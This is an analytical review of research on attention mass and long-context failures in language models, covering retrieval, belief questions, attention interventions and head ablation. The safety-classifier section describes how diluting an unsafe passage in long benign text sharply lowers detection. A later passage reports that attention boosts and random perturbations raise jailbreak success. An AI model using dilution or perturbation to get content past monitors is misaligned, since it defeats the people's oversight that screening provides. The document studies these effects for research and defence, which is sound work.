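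In contexts without a rival, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, which makes the headline result less impressive. The losses there were small, so there was little to explain, but it also means that much of attention's overall explanatory power comes from distinguishing contexts that contain rivals from contexts that don't. Attention still explained about a third of the variance among long contexts with competing statements, all of which contained at least one rival, so it captured somewhat more than whether a rival was present. But the number of rivals also varied between those contexts.

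Liu reports that once attention is known, adding the number of rivals to the fit explains at most four more percentage points of the variance. The paper doesn't report how much attention adds once the number of rivals is known. That comparison is the one that matters for closed models, because a researcher can count the rivals in a prompt but can't measure the attention.

The study doesn't show that length is harmless in general. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, padding the prompt to 4,096 tokens with visible blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%. Du and colleagues had earlier concluded that length alone hurts performance, after hiding the filler from the model's attention while leaving a gap in the position numbering where it had been. Liu repeated this in the retrieval task with the same model. Hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by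 46 percentage points, whereas leaving the filler visible didn't lower it at all. The model evidently handles the gap badly, so the method doesn't isolate the effect of length.

These results are only predictive, because Liu never changed the attention to see whether the loss would change too. The attention analysis covered models with at most 3 billion parameters.

### Thresholds and slopes

To find the attention level at which a model starts to fail, researchers need a dose-response curve, with the failure rate or loss measured at many levels of attention, because a share of variance doesn't show it. In Liu's curve for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until the attention mass on the hidden sentence falls to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short context, and then rises steeply. Liu found that this threshold depends on the model and gives a value only for this one.

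The slopes in the table average over the flat and steep parts of such curves, but they still show roughly how much models differ. Under a straight-line fit with slope β, halving the mass divides the probability of the right code by 2<sup>β</sup>. This factor is 2.6 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4.7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 16 for OLMo-2-1B. Liu warns against comparing losses across models, partly because some split the code into three tokens and others into five. But the two Qwen models come from the same family and split the code the same way, and the larger one's slope is still more than 50% higher.

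The dose can also be an amount of text. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, asked models questions whose answer was in one passage among many, and varied the share of the other passages that were misleading, meaning that they were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. If *p* is that share, their formula for the attention mass on the right passage is

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

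Here *a* is the total pull of the other passages if all of them are easy to ignore, *b* is their total pull if all of them are misleading, and *c* is the pull of everything else in the prompt, each relative to the pull of the right passage. In a long context *a* and *b* are far larger than the remaining terms, so the mass relative to its starting value is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha(p)}{\alpha(0)} \approx \frac{1}{1 + p\left(\frac{b}{a} - 1\right)}$$

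If the misleading passages score 3.5 higher than the easy ones before softmax, *b*/*a* is *e*<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 33. Making a tenth of the passages misleading then cuts the mass by 76%, the same drop that Gao and colleagues give as an illustration. Making all the rest misleading removes only another 21% of the original mass.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern. In one test with 128,000-token contexts, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total accuracy loss occurred within the first 10% of misleading passages, compared with the 10% that an even decline would have produced.

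This is compatible with Liu's curve, even though that curve starts out flat, because the two have different horizontal axes. A few misleading passages can take so much attention that the model crosses its threshold almost at once, and adding more then has little effect because the model is already failing. A study that tests only a clean context and a heavily contaminated one would miss both the threshold and the point where the damage levels off.

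### Safety classifiers

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) studied a more practical task than retrieving a four-digit code. It tested 15 open safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe, usually to screen what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. The researchers placed short labelled passages in ordinary Wikipedia text and had the classifiers judge the whole text. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%, while the share of safe texts that they labelled correctly hardly changed.

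Chen and colleagues traced the error from attention to scores to verdicts in six of the classifiers. They measured attention from the last token of the input, where the model produces its verdict, and averaged it over all heads and layers. The mass on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts. Since the texts grew 128 times longer, the passage clearly still received more attention for its length than the filler did. The margin, the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", shrank in all six models. In several of them, much of the distribution dropped below zero, where the verdict turns to "safe". The models caught fewer unsafe texts as the margin shrank.

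To separate dilution from length, the team built a second set of texts that grew just as long but consisted entirely of copies of the unsafe passage. Across all 15 classifiers, the share caught fell from 85% to 68%, a drop of 18 points, compared with 51 for the diluted texts. In the six models they examined internally, the attention mass on the passage was higher in the longest texts than in the shortest, and the margin did not shrink systematically. Dilution therefore seems to account for most of the decline, though the copied texts also contain far more unsafe material, which may make them easier to catch.

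The statistical link between the steps is weaker evidence than it appears. After controlling for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and the share caught, and 0.56 between attention and the share caught. But these correlations come from 48 averages, one for each of the six models at each of eight lengths, and not from single trials. Controlling for length doesn't remove differences between models, and a model that is better at the whole task may have both more attention on the passage and more correct verdicts. The eight averages from each model also aren't independent observations, so the very small p-values in the paper overstate the certainty.

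Attention also can't explain every error. At the longest length, four of the 15 classifiers often failed to produce a readable verdict, in one case for 40% of texts. The researchers counted these outputs as wrong. Although attention mass fell by broadly similar factors in the six models, the share of unsafe texts they still caught at the longest length ranged from 14.5% to 50.3%.

Classifiers were slightly more likely to catch the unsafe passage when the filler was on the same topic than when it was random, which Liu's results would not suggest. In Liu's task, similar statements could supply a wrong answer, but harmless text on the same topic doesn't compete with the unsafe passage in this way. Chen and colleagues think the related text keeps the model sensitive to the subject.

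Their simplest remedy is to split a long text into short chunks, classify each one, and label the whole text unsafe if any chunk is. On their own benchmark, with the chunk size adjusted to the length of the text, this raised the six classifiers' average F1 score from 65 to 82, but it also raised the rate of false alarms on safe texts from 17% to 29%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) The improvement fits the dilution account, because the unsafe passage makes up more of a chunk than of the whole text. But each extra chunk is also another chance to raise an alarm, so part of the gain in catching unsafe texts would appear even if dilution played no role. A second remedy, which sharpens the attention of selected heads inside the model, raised F1 to 76.

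### When wrong answers come with more attention

In the retrieval and classification studies, low attention goes with failure. Nguyen and Salim found the reverse in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (August 2026). Their prompts have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options yes, no and undeterminable. The correct answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. Models often answer incorrectly when X is false, apparently because they judge whether X is true instead of answering the question.

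The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each false claim, they measured the attention from the last token of the prompt to both occurrences of the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, this average was higher on questions the model answered wrongly. The difference was statistically significant in nine, where it ranged from 14% to 86%. In the tenth, Llama 3.2 3B, it was 1%. Longer claims receive more attention because they have more tokens, so the researchers also compared right and wrong answers while holding claim length fixed. The same nine differences remained significant.

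A difference between averages is a weaker result than Liu's, since it doesn't show how well attention would predict the answer to a single question. The absolute masses were also small. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which had the largest relative difference, they were 0.038 for right answers and 0.071 for wrong ones. Still, the direction of the difference is consistent and fits what the models wrote. When a model checked the facts in its written reasoning, it answered 25% of questions about false claims correctly, compared with 76% when it didn't. Reminding the models that their job was not fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over the ten models and four phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think".

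*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in the same direction for instructions. The researchers took problems that a model had already solved and added constraints drawn from its own solution, such as a word count that the solution met. Models then failed some of the problems. In seven models tested on maths, attention to the constraints was higher in the failed answers than in the successful ones. The researchers measured attention with a ratio rather than attention mass. At each step, they found the smallest set of tokens that together held half of a head's attention, calculated what share of those tokens belonged to the constraints, and divided that by the constraints' share of the context.

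The gap in attention to the constraints between failed and successful answers was widest near the end of the answer. This leaves open whether the attention or the failure came first, since a model that has already gone wrong might attend to the constraints again. Whether more attention predicts failure or success also depends on what the researchers count as failure. In a separate test that required certain keywords, models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Attention to the constraints might well predict both success at following them and failure at the maths in the same answers.

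Whether more attention to a text predicts success or failure seems to depend on the text's role in the task. Liu's hidden sentence contains the answer and the unsafe passage decides the verdict, so a model that overlooks either will fail. The false claim distracts from the user's question. A system prompt can play both roles, because it may contain the rule that the model needs along with examples or forbidden words that mislead it. Researchers who attribute a chatbot's disobedience to a loss of attention to its system prompt therefore can't assume that the relationship found in a retrieval task applies. They have to establish the relationship for the instructions and the kind of failure in question.

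### From a fall in mass to a failure rate

Even if we know whether failures become more or less common as attention falls, we can't work out how many to expect from the size of the fall alone. Suppose that in two models, A and B, the average attention mass on the system prompt falls from 0.60 in a short conversation to 0.35 in a long one. Model A breaks its instructions when the mass is below 0.40, and model B when it is below 0.30. In a long conversation with average mass, A therefore fails and B doesn't, although the measured fall is the same in both.

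Real trials vary around the average. If the mass on single trials follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model fails below a threshold θ, the failure rate is

$$F = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the two models fail at these rates:

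| Average mass | Model A (threshold 0.40) | Model B (threshold 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.45 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.35 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 84% |

The spread matters as well. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the rates at an average mass of 0.35 would be 69% and 31%.

A fall in an open model's attention mass can suggest why a closed model fails, but researchers can't use it to estimate how often. If A is the open model and B the closed one, a researcher who assumes that B fails as often as A would expect a failure rate of 84% when the true rate is 16%. Knowing that B's attention mass had also fallen to 0.35 would not correct the mistake, because the researcher would still need B's threshold. Outsiders can measure neither B's mass nor its threshold. Liu's results give no reason to expect the two models' thresholds to match, since thresholds differ even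 among small open models on a single task.

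## Changing attention to see whether behaviour changes

In Liu's retrieval test, a rival statement draws attention away from the right sentence and also supplies a wrong code for the model to copy. Attention mass would therefore predict the error even if only the copying caused it. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the attention without changing the text and see whether the answer changes.

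There is also no fixed exchange rate between attention and influence. Let *W<sub>o</sub>* be the matrix that the network applies to a head's output, and *u<sub>y</sub>* the vector that it uses to turn its final internal vector into a score for answer *y*. Through one head, token *j* then contributes directly to that score

$$\phi_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j} \; u_y^{\top} W_o W_v h_j$$

If the terms that multiply a head's attention weight come to zero, increasing its attention does not raise the answer's score. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with two heads that both attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki". One puts 0.30 of its attention on the phrase and contributes nothing to the score for "Yuki". The other puts 0.08 of its attention there but adds 1.3 to the score, which multiplies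 the odds of that answer by about 3.7.

The formula covers only the direct contribution. Later layers can amplify, cancel or transform what a head adds, so a head with a direct contribution of zero may still add something that a later layer uses. Measuring the head's total effect requires an experiment.

### Shuffled and substituted weights, 2019

Researchers had an early version of this argument about much simpler models. A recurrent network turned each word of a text into a vector, a single attention layer took a weighted average of the vectors, and a classifier made a prediction from that average. People often displayed the weights as a heatmap and used the highlighted words to explain the prediction.

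Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping the word vectors fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the prediction often barely changed. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model had found diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words determine the answer.

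Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced the substitute weights. They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by retraining models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. The F1 score on one news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there could hardly have mattered. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

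Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. The models did so without any real loss of accuracy, though their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's substitutes did. But the new weights were less useful to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the alternatives should worry anyone who treats attention as the one true explanation of a prediction.

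A head in a large language model has far more of this freedom. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) works through the algebra. If a head's value vectors have 128 numbers each, so does its output, however long the text. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the weights can vary in 999 independent ways, since they must add up to 1, and at least 871 of these leave the output unchanged. In the simplest case, two tokens have identical value vectors, and weight can move from one to the other without changing the output, even if only one of them is in the system prompt.

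To remove this slack, they keep only the part of the weights that affects the head's output, which they call efficient attention. They report that swapping one such pattern for another does change predictions. They also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, and so could serve as shares of attention, but the claim is wrong. If three tokens have values of 1, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the method gives the third token a weight of about −0.15. The method can still show whether a change in attention could affect a head's output, but summing its weights over a system prompt doesn't give an attention mass.

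### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya changed attention in four small open models in July 2026. They had proposed that articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens, relay context along a sentence. If so, more attention to these tokens should help a model use text further back. They therefore added a constant bias, δ, to the score of every function token before softmax, in every head and layer. Values of δ ranged from 0.1 to 2, and a δ of 2 multiplies a function token's weight relative to other tokens by *e*², or about 7.4.

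At that setting, they checked that attention had moved. The average weight on function tokens five places back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B. These are increases of 16% and 24%. The effects, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Repeat runs | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None (largest gain 0.33, not significant) |
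| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | None |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Preliminary harm, up to 5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Mixed: gains of up to 2.82 at short distances, losses of up to 1.53 at long ones |

In OPT-1.3B, gains averaged 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, and losses averaged 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. Dangal and Shakya count this as a net effect of about zero. They conclude that average attention at a distance mostly describes what a model is doing and doesn't cause it.

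The evidence for this is thin. They verified the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and they acknowledge that sinks could have absorbed the added bias at the longer distances. The measured rise is also oddly small. If function tokens hold a share *m* of a head's attention, a δ of 2 should raise each one's weight by a factor of 7.4/(1 + 6.4*m*). For a rise of only about 20%, function tokens would already need to have about 80% of the attention. It is more likely that the check averaged over all tokens five places back, since the starting values almost match the averages for all tokens in another of their experiments, 0.0113 and 0.0110.

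The results are unclear too. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", but their only formula for it uses attention weights, and they don't define the behavioural score. In Llama-3.2-3B, the largest harm came from the weakest bias, a δ of 0.1, which raises the relative weight of function tokens by about 10%. If attention to these tokens caused the harm, a bias twenty times as large should have done more.

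Even a flawless null result here wouldn't show that attention to instructions is unimportant. The bias favours all commas and prepositions, wherever they appear, over the content words around them. It therefore tests the relay hypothesis, not the claim that a chatbot disobeys because it attends too little to its instructions.

Predictions did change when Dangal and Shakya inserted new commas at approximate clause boundaries instead of boosting existing function tokens. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya infer that function tokens help because of what the model computes at them, not because of the attention they receive. But the random words went in at random positions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of token type from the effect of position.

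### A retrieval test that points the other way

Dangal and Shakya's other argument comes from a comparison between models. They gave each model four facts about people with invented names, separated by filler, and then a cue for one of them. A trial counted as a success if the model ranked the right name above the other three, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They ran 200 trials at each distance.

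At a distance of 10 tokens, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B succeeded in about the same share of trials, 36.0% and 35.5%. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya call this their best evidence that the fall in attention doesn't determine retrieval, and say the difference is the opposite of what they would predict from attention.

The ranking of the three models fits the prediction that models which keep more of their attention over distance retrieve better. Between distances of 5 and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B, 90% in Llama-3.2-1B and 92% in GPT-2. OPT-1.3B retrieved better than Llama-3.2-1B, and GPT-2 succeeded only 10% of the time. Three models would line up like this by chance one time in six, and they differ in many other ways, so the ranking is very weak evidence that attention matters, though it can't count against that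 claim.

The results within each model are harder to reconcile with attention as the cause. Both Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B did better as the distance grew, even though average attention fell. However, increasing the distance to the right fact also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. All the models were base models without chat training and had at most 3.2 billion parameters. The test also can't settle a causal question, because it is a comparison that changes no weights.

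### More attention to the instructions

Li and colleagues had already raised attention to the system prompt itself in 2024, with split-softmax. After softmax, this method replaces the prompt's attention mass π with π<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

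With *k* = 0.5, a mass of 0.10 becomes 0.32 and a mass of 0.50 becomes 0.71. The weights still add up to 1, and the relative weights stay the same among tokens within the prompt and among tokens outside it.

They tested split-softmax on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 chat model in 16-turn conversations, using 20 pairings of five system prompts. Stronger settings made the model follow its system prompt better but lowered its accuracy on MMLU questions asked midway through the conversation. For the same drop in MMLU accuracy, split-softmax improved prompt-following at least as much as two alternatives: repeating the system prompt before some of the user's messages, and classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt.

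More attention to a prompt can therefore increase obedience, but that doesn't show that a loss of attention caused the disobedience. The timing of the benefit also fits poorly with the attention explanation. When the two methods lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation and worse later, when there should have been more lost attention to restore. This doesn't refute the explanation, because repetition also raises attention to the instructions by adding copies of them closer to the end. But the study didn't test whether boosting attention to an irrelevant passage by the same amount would have the same effect, or whether lowering attention to the instructions early on would make the model start to drift.

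Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, used the same kind of constant bias as Dangal and Shakya, but applied it to the instructions. They multiplied the relative weight of instruction tokens by up to 20 in every head and layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Success at adopting a persona rose from 86% to 92.5%, and at expressing a requested emotion from 69% to 88%. Success at question answering stayed at 62.5%, and at avoiding toxic text it fell from 64% to 62%, well within the margin of error. The contrast with the null results for function tokens suggests that it matters which tokens get the extra attention, though the models and tasks also differed.

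Boosting attention to the instructions produced its largest gain on jailbreak tasks, which measure whether a model complies with requests it would normally refuse. The success rate rose from 0% to 59%. But in the same table, pushing the model's internal vectors in a random direction gave a success rate of 82.5%. Many kinds of disturbance seem to stop this model from refusing, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to the extra attention to the instructions.

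The study also shows that too large a boost in attention can make an answer worse. SpotLight, an earlier method that forces a minimum share of attention onto the instructions, scored highest on the emotion tasks, at 93%. But at a high setting, a model that had to sound sad while defining art wrote only about being sad. A score that measured only whether the model followed the instruction to sound sad would have counted this answer as a success.

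### Switching off heads

Averages over all heads can hide the few that matter, so another approach is to switch off selected heads and see what the model can no longer do. Gema and colleagues choose heads with LOCOS, which scores each head by what it adds to the right answer. It sums the contributions φ over the passage that holds the answer, then subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text. A head that adds the same amount to the answer wherever it attends therefore scores zero.

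The researchers tested the method on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which a model has to find a fact by its meaning because the question shares few words with it. The intact Qwen3-8B had a ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1, of 0.401. Switching off the top 50 LOCOS heads, about 4% of the total, reduced the score to zero. Switching off random heads had little effect, leaving it between 0.358 and 0.402. A standard way of finding retrieval heads is to pick those that attend to the word the model is about to produce. Switching off 50 heads chosen this way reduced the score only to 0.292.

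Removing heads that support the right answer from elsewhere in the text barely affected performance. This control guards against a circular result, in which the LOCOS heads matter simply because removing them lowers the right answer's score. Recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic also stayed near normal after the top LOCOS heads were removed, so the damage was largely specific to using the context.

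The researchers switched heads off by replacing each head's query vector with its average over a sample of texts. This changes where a head attends but not its value vectors, so the collapse in retrieval shows that it depends on where these 50 heads attend. That is compatible with a weak effect of average attention over more than a thousand heads.

Attention can be a decent guide to the important heads. When the researchers kept the comparison between the passage and other text but used attention weights instead of contributions, removing the top 50 heads cut the Qwen3-8B score to 0.148. This simpler method did about as well as LOCOS in two of the other five models. It did better in Gemma-3-27B, where removing its top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Measuring heads' contributions is still more reliable overall. In Qwen3-32B, removing 50 heads left a score of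 0.346 with the attention version and 0.077 with LOCOS.

The important heads also vary with the task. Removing the same 50 heads from Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy from 55% to 8% on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In the two Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B, heads chosen by the standard method mattered more on that test. All of these experiments show what a model needs to succeed, but they don't show that an intact model fails because these heads attend to the wrong place. LOCOS also picks its heads using only trials that the model got right.

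### Hiding the competing text

If dilution causes failures in long contexts, removing the other text from attention should prevent them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They put the information needed for a problem at the start, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 masked tokens in between, which the model couldn't attend to. The model could then attend only to the text it would have in a short prompt, but with a large gap in the middle.

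With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy still dropped by 50 percentage points on adding up a few numbers from a list, 21 on MMLU, 20 on school maths problems and 50 on writing code. Mistral lost between 8 and 34 points. Competition from visible filler therefore can't be the only thing that lowers these models' accuracy in a long prompt.

That doesn't rule out low attention as the cause. These models encode the distance between tokens in the attention scores, so the gap can lower the question's attention to the information even if nothing lies between them. Masking removed the competition for attention, but Du and colleagues didn't measure attention afterwards.

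The masking itself may also do damage. Llama lost 19 points on writing code when the gap held visible blank space, but 50 when the gap was masked. If masking only removed a distraction, it shouldn't have increased the loss. Liu later found a similar effect in a different model, where masking filler hurt retrieval but leaving it visible did not.

Another part of the study gives better evidence that something besides failed retrieval is involved. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Llama could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, although its accuracy at answering them fell by 24 points. Performance also fell by up to 20% when the researchers put blank space before the information and kept the information right next to the question. But the model recited and solved the problems in separate runs with different prompts, and a model may well attend to a text more closely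 when its task is to copy it.

### A procedure for testing the cause

Suppose a model's attention mass on its system prompt falls from 0.60 early in a conversation to 0.35 late in it, while the share of replies that obey the prompt falls from 95% to 75%. Researchers can test whether the fall in attention causes the fall in obedience by changing the attention and checking whether obedience changes.

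1. Predict the direction and size of the effect. If lost attention explains the whole decline, restoring the mass to 0.60 should recover about 20 points. The sign depends on the text: going by Nguyen and Salim's results, more attention to a false claim might well make answers worse.

2. Change attention by an amount that occurs naturally. To move a mass from one value to another with split-softmax, the exponent has to be the logarithm of the new value divided by the logarithm of the old one. That is 0.49 for raising 0.35 to 0.60, and 2.06 for the reverse. Every head has its own mass, so the exponent has to be set for each head and token. Very large changes put the model in states it never reaches by itself.

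3. Measure attention again after the change, at the position and distance that the claim concerns. A change in an early layer alters the vectors that later layers receive, and with them the later attention weights, so the check has to cover every layer.

4. Compare with matched controls. One control gives the same extra mass to an irrelevant passage of equal length. Another deals with a side effect: boosting the instructions also takes attention away from the conversation. Researchers can move the same amount of attention from the conversation to the sink, which adds almost nothing to a head's output. If obedience recovers just as well, the model needed less of the conversation, and not more of the instructions. When switching off heads, the control is an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

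5. Test both directions. Restoring the mass late in the conversation shows whether low attention is *necessary* for the failure. Lowering it early on shows whether low attention is *sufficient* to produce one. These can come apart when there are several causes or routes. In an example from Naim and Asher, several passages of a film review may each be enough for a favourable verdict, so taking attention away from any one of them changes nothing.

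6. Check for general damage, with questions that don't depend on the instructions and with separate scores for fluency and relevance.

The outcomes support different claims about the model under test:

| Outcome | What researchers can conclude |
|---|---|
| Restoring the mass repairs obedience, lowering it causes similar failures, and the controls do neither | The fall in attention explains the failure, to the extent that restoring it repairs the loss |
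| Only restoring the mass has an effect | Attention can improve obedience, but something else also has to go wrong before the model fails |
| Only lowering the mass has an effect | The model needs this attention, but the late failures have at least one other cause |
| Attention moves as intended and obedience stays the same in both directions | Attention mass, as measured, doesn't control this behaviour within the range tested, although single heads or indirect routes still might |
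| A control has the same effect | The effect isn't specific to attention on the instructions |
| Unrelated abilities fall as well | The intervention may simply have damaged the model |
| Nobody checked that attention moved | Nothing about attention, whatever happened to the behaviour |

If restoring the attention mass only raises obedience from 75% to 85%, lost attention accounts for about half of the decline, provided the controls leave obedience at 75%.

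A null result is also weak evidence if there are too few trials. With 200 separate trials in each condition and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. Such an experiment could easily miss an effect of five points, which might be all that attention contributes. Running the same prompts with and without the intervention usually narrows the margin, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out.

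## Repeating the finding across open models

Suppose that in one open model, restoring attention to the system prompt makes the model obey it again, and the control interventions don't. Researchers can repeat the experiment in other open models to check whether the result is specific to the first, but they must first decide what would count as finding the same mechanism.

### What counts as the same mechanism

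The address of a head can't settle it. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so if head 5 in layer 24 does a job in one model, there is no reason to expect head 5 to do it in a retrained copy. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

- functional: the parts do the same job, so removing them changes behaviour in the same way;
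- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training;
- positional: they sit at a similar depth, counted either in layers or as a fraction of all the layers;
- relational: they connect to other parts of the model in similar ways;
- configurational: their weights have a similar geometry.

Trott considers functional correspondence the only kind that is strictly necessary. It is also the only kind that matters for most claims about closed models. For example, the claim that a chatbot disobeys because it attends too little to its instructions doesn't depend on which heads attend to them or when those heads formed.

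Trott tested the scheme by looking for 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and are among the simplest heads a transformer can have. The search covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times on the same data from different random starting weights. At 16 points in training, Trott measured the average attention weight each head gave to the preceding token in English stories.

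The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. The curves for the strongest head had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The larger models still developed 1-back heads earlier and more strongly. High correlations don't rule out such differences, because any two curves that start low, jump at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. The heads' position was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, although the runs differed only in their random start. Trott measured where the heads attend but didn't remove any, so the study doesn't test functional correspondence.

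Researchers who repeat an attention measurement in another model should reuse the procedure for choosing heads, not the list of heads. For example, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of subject–verb agreement, ranks the heads afresh in each model, compares their roles within that model, and brings together only the resulting similarity scores from different models.

### Design choices

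Open transformers look much alike on paper, yet small differences in design can have large effects on long prompts. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained a set of 26 models called OlmPool, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All of them learned from the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, followed by 10 billion tokens of long text. The models differed mainly in four choices, each of which at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families has made:

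- normalisation, and above all whether the model rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them (QK norm);
- whether heads share keys and values, as in grouped-query attention;
- whether three of every four layers attend only to a sliding window of 4,096 tokens;
- whether the first stage of training used texts of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

On HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks, scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, so the worst model scored 47% below the best. Most of the four choices lowered scores only slightly on their own. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by 9 points on average in models with it. The number of the four choices used in a model explained 67% of the variance in scores, more than a regression that weighted each choice separately.

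The average result on 16 standard short-prompt benchmarks explained only 17% of the variance in long-context scores, so two models can seem equally capable in everyday tests but fail at very different rates in long conversations. More training on long text didn't close the gap between designs. After 50 billion tokens of it, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design had after 1 billion.

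Bertsch and colleagues also hid a short fact, or needle, in long documents and measured how much attention it received at the end of the prompt. Models with QK norm all gave the needle less attention than models without. But across all the models tested, attention to the needle was at best slightly correlated with long-context scores. The share of attention on the first 100 tokens, which the researchers counted as the sink, predicted the scores better. It explained 38% of the variance, and models with *more* attention on the sink scored higher.

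This doesn't contradict Liu's retrieval results, because Liu compared trials within one model, whereas Bertsch and colleagues compared different models on a broader set of tasks. Since the attention mass at which failures begin differs between models, researchers should estimate the link between attention and failure in each model separately before comparing them. If they pool the raw masses, they may find no relationship even when every model has one.

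The Llama 3 design was one of the best in the pool. Much of the research on extending context has used Llama models. That research and any attention study that uses only Llama may therefore have examined a design with unusually mild long-context problems. However, the models in the pool are weak by current standards and have no chat training. The researchers also found hardly any heads that specialise in retrieval, possibly because the models were too weak to have them.

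Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that grouped-query attention also changes how many heads a task depends on. The study compared three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time until performance dropped by 80%. For copying from random sequences, this took 22 and 28 heads in the two Pythia models that could do the task, and two to six in the Qwen models. For recalling facts that all the models in a family knew, it took 50 to 135 heads in Pythia and one in Qwen, though another part of the paper gives eight for the smallest Qwen model.

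The comparison is uneven. In these Qwen models, six or seven query heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one set disables all of them, while in Pythia it disables only one head. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for facts was in the first layer, where damage may disrupt the processing of any input. Venkatesh controlled for this by removing heads from other layers, which doesn't rule it out. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The result is a good reason to expect head-removal experiments to give different results across model families, but it doesn't establish that grouped-query attention is the cause.

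### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a recent example, Marin, released in November 2026. Marin has 535 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token, and only every fourth layer attends to the full context. Most models in attention studies are dense, meaning every token passes through all the parameters.

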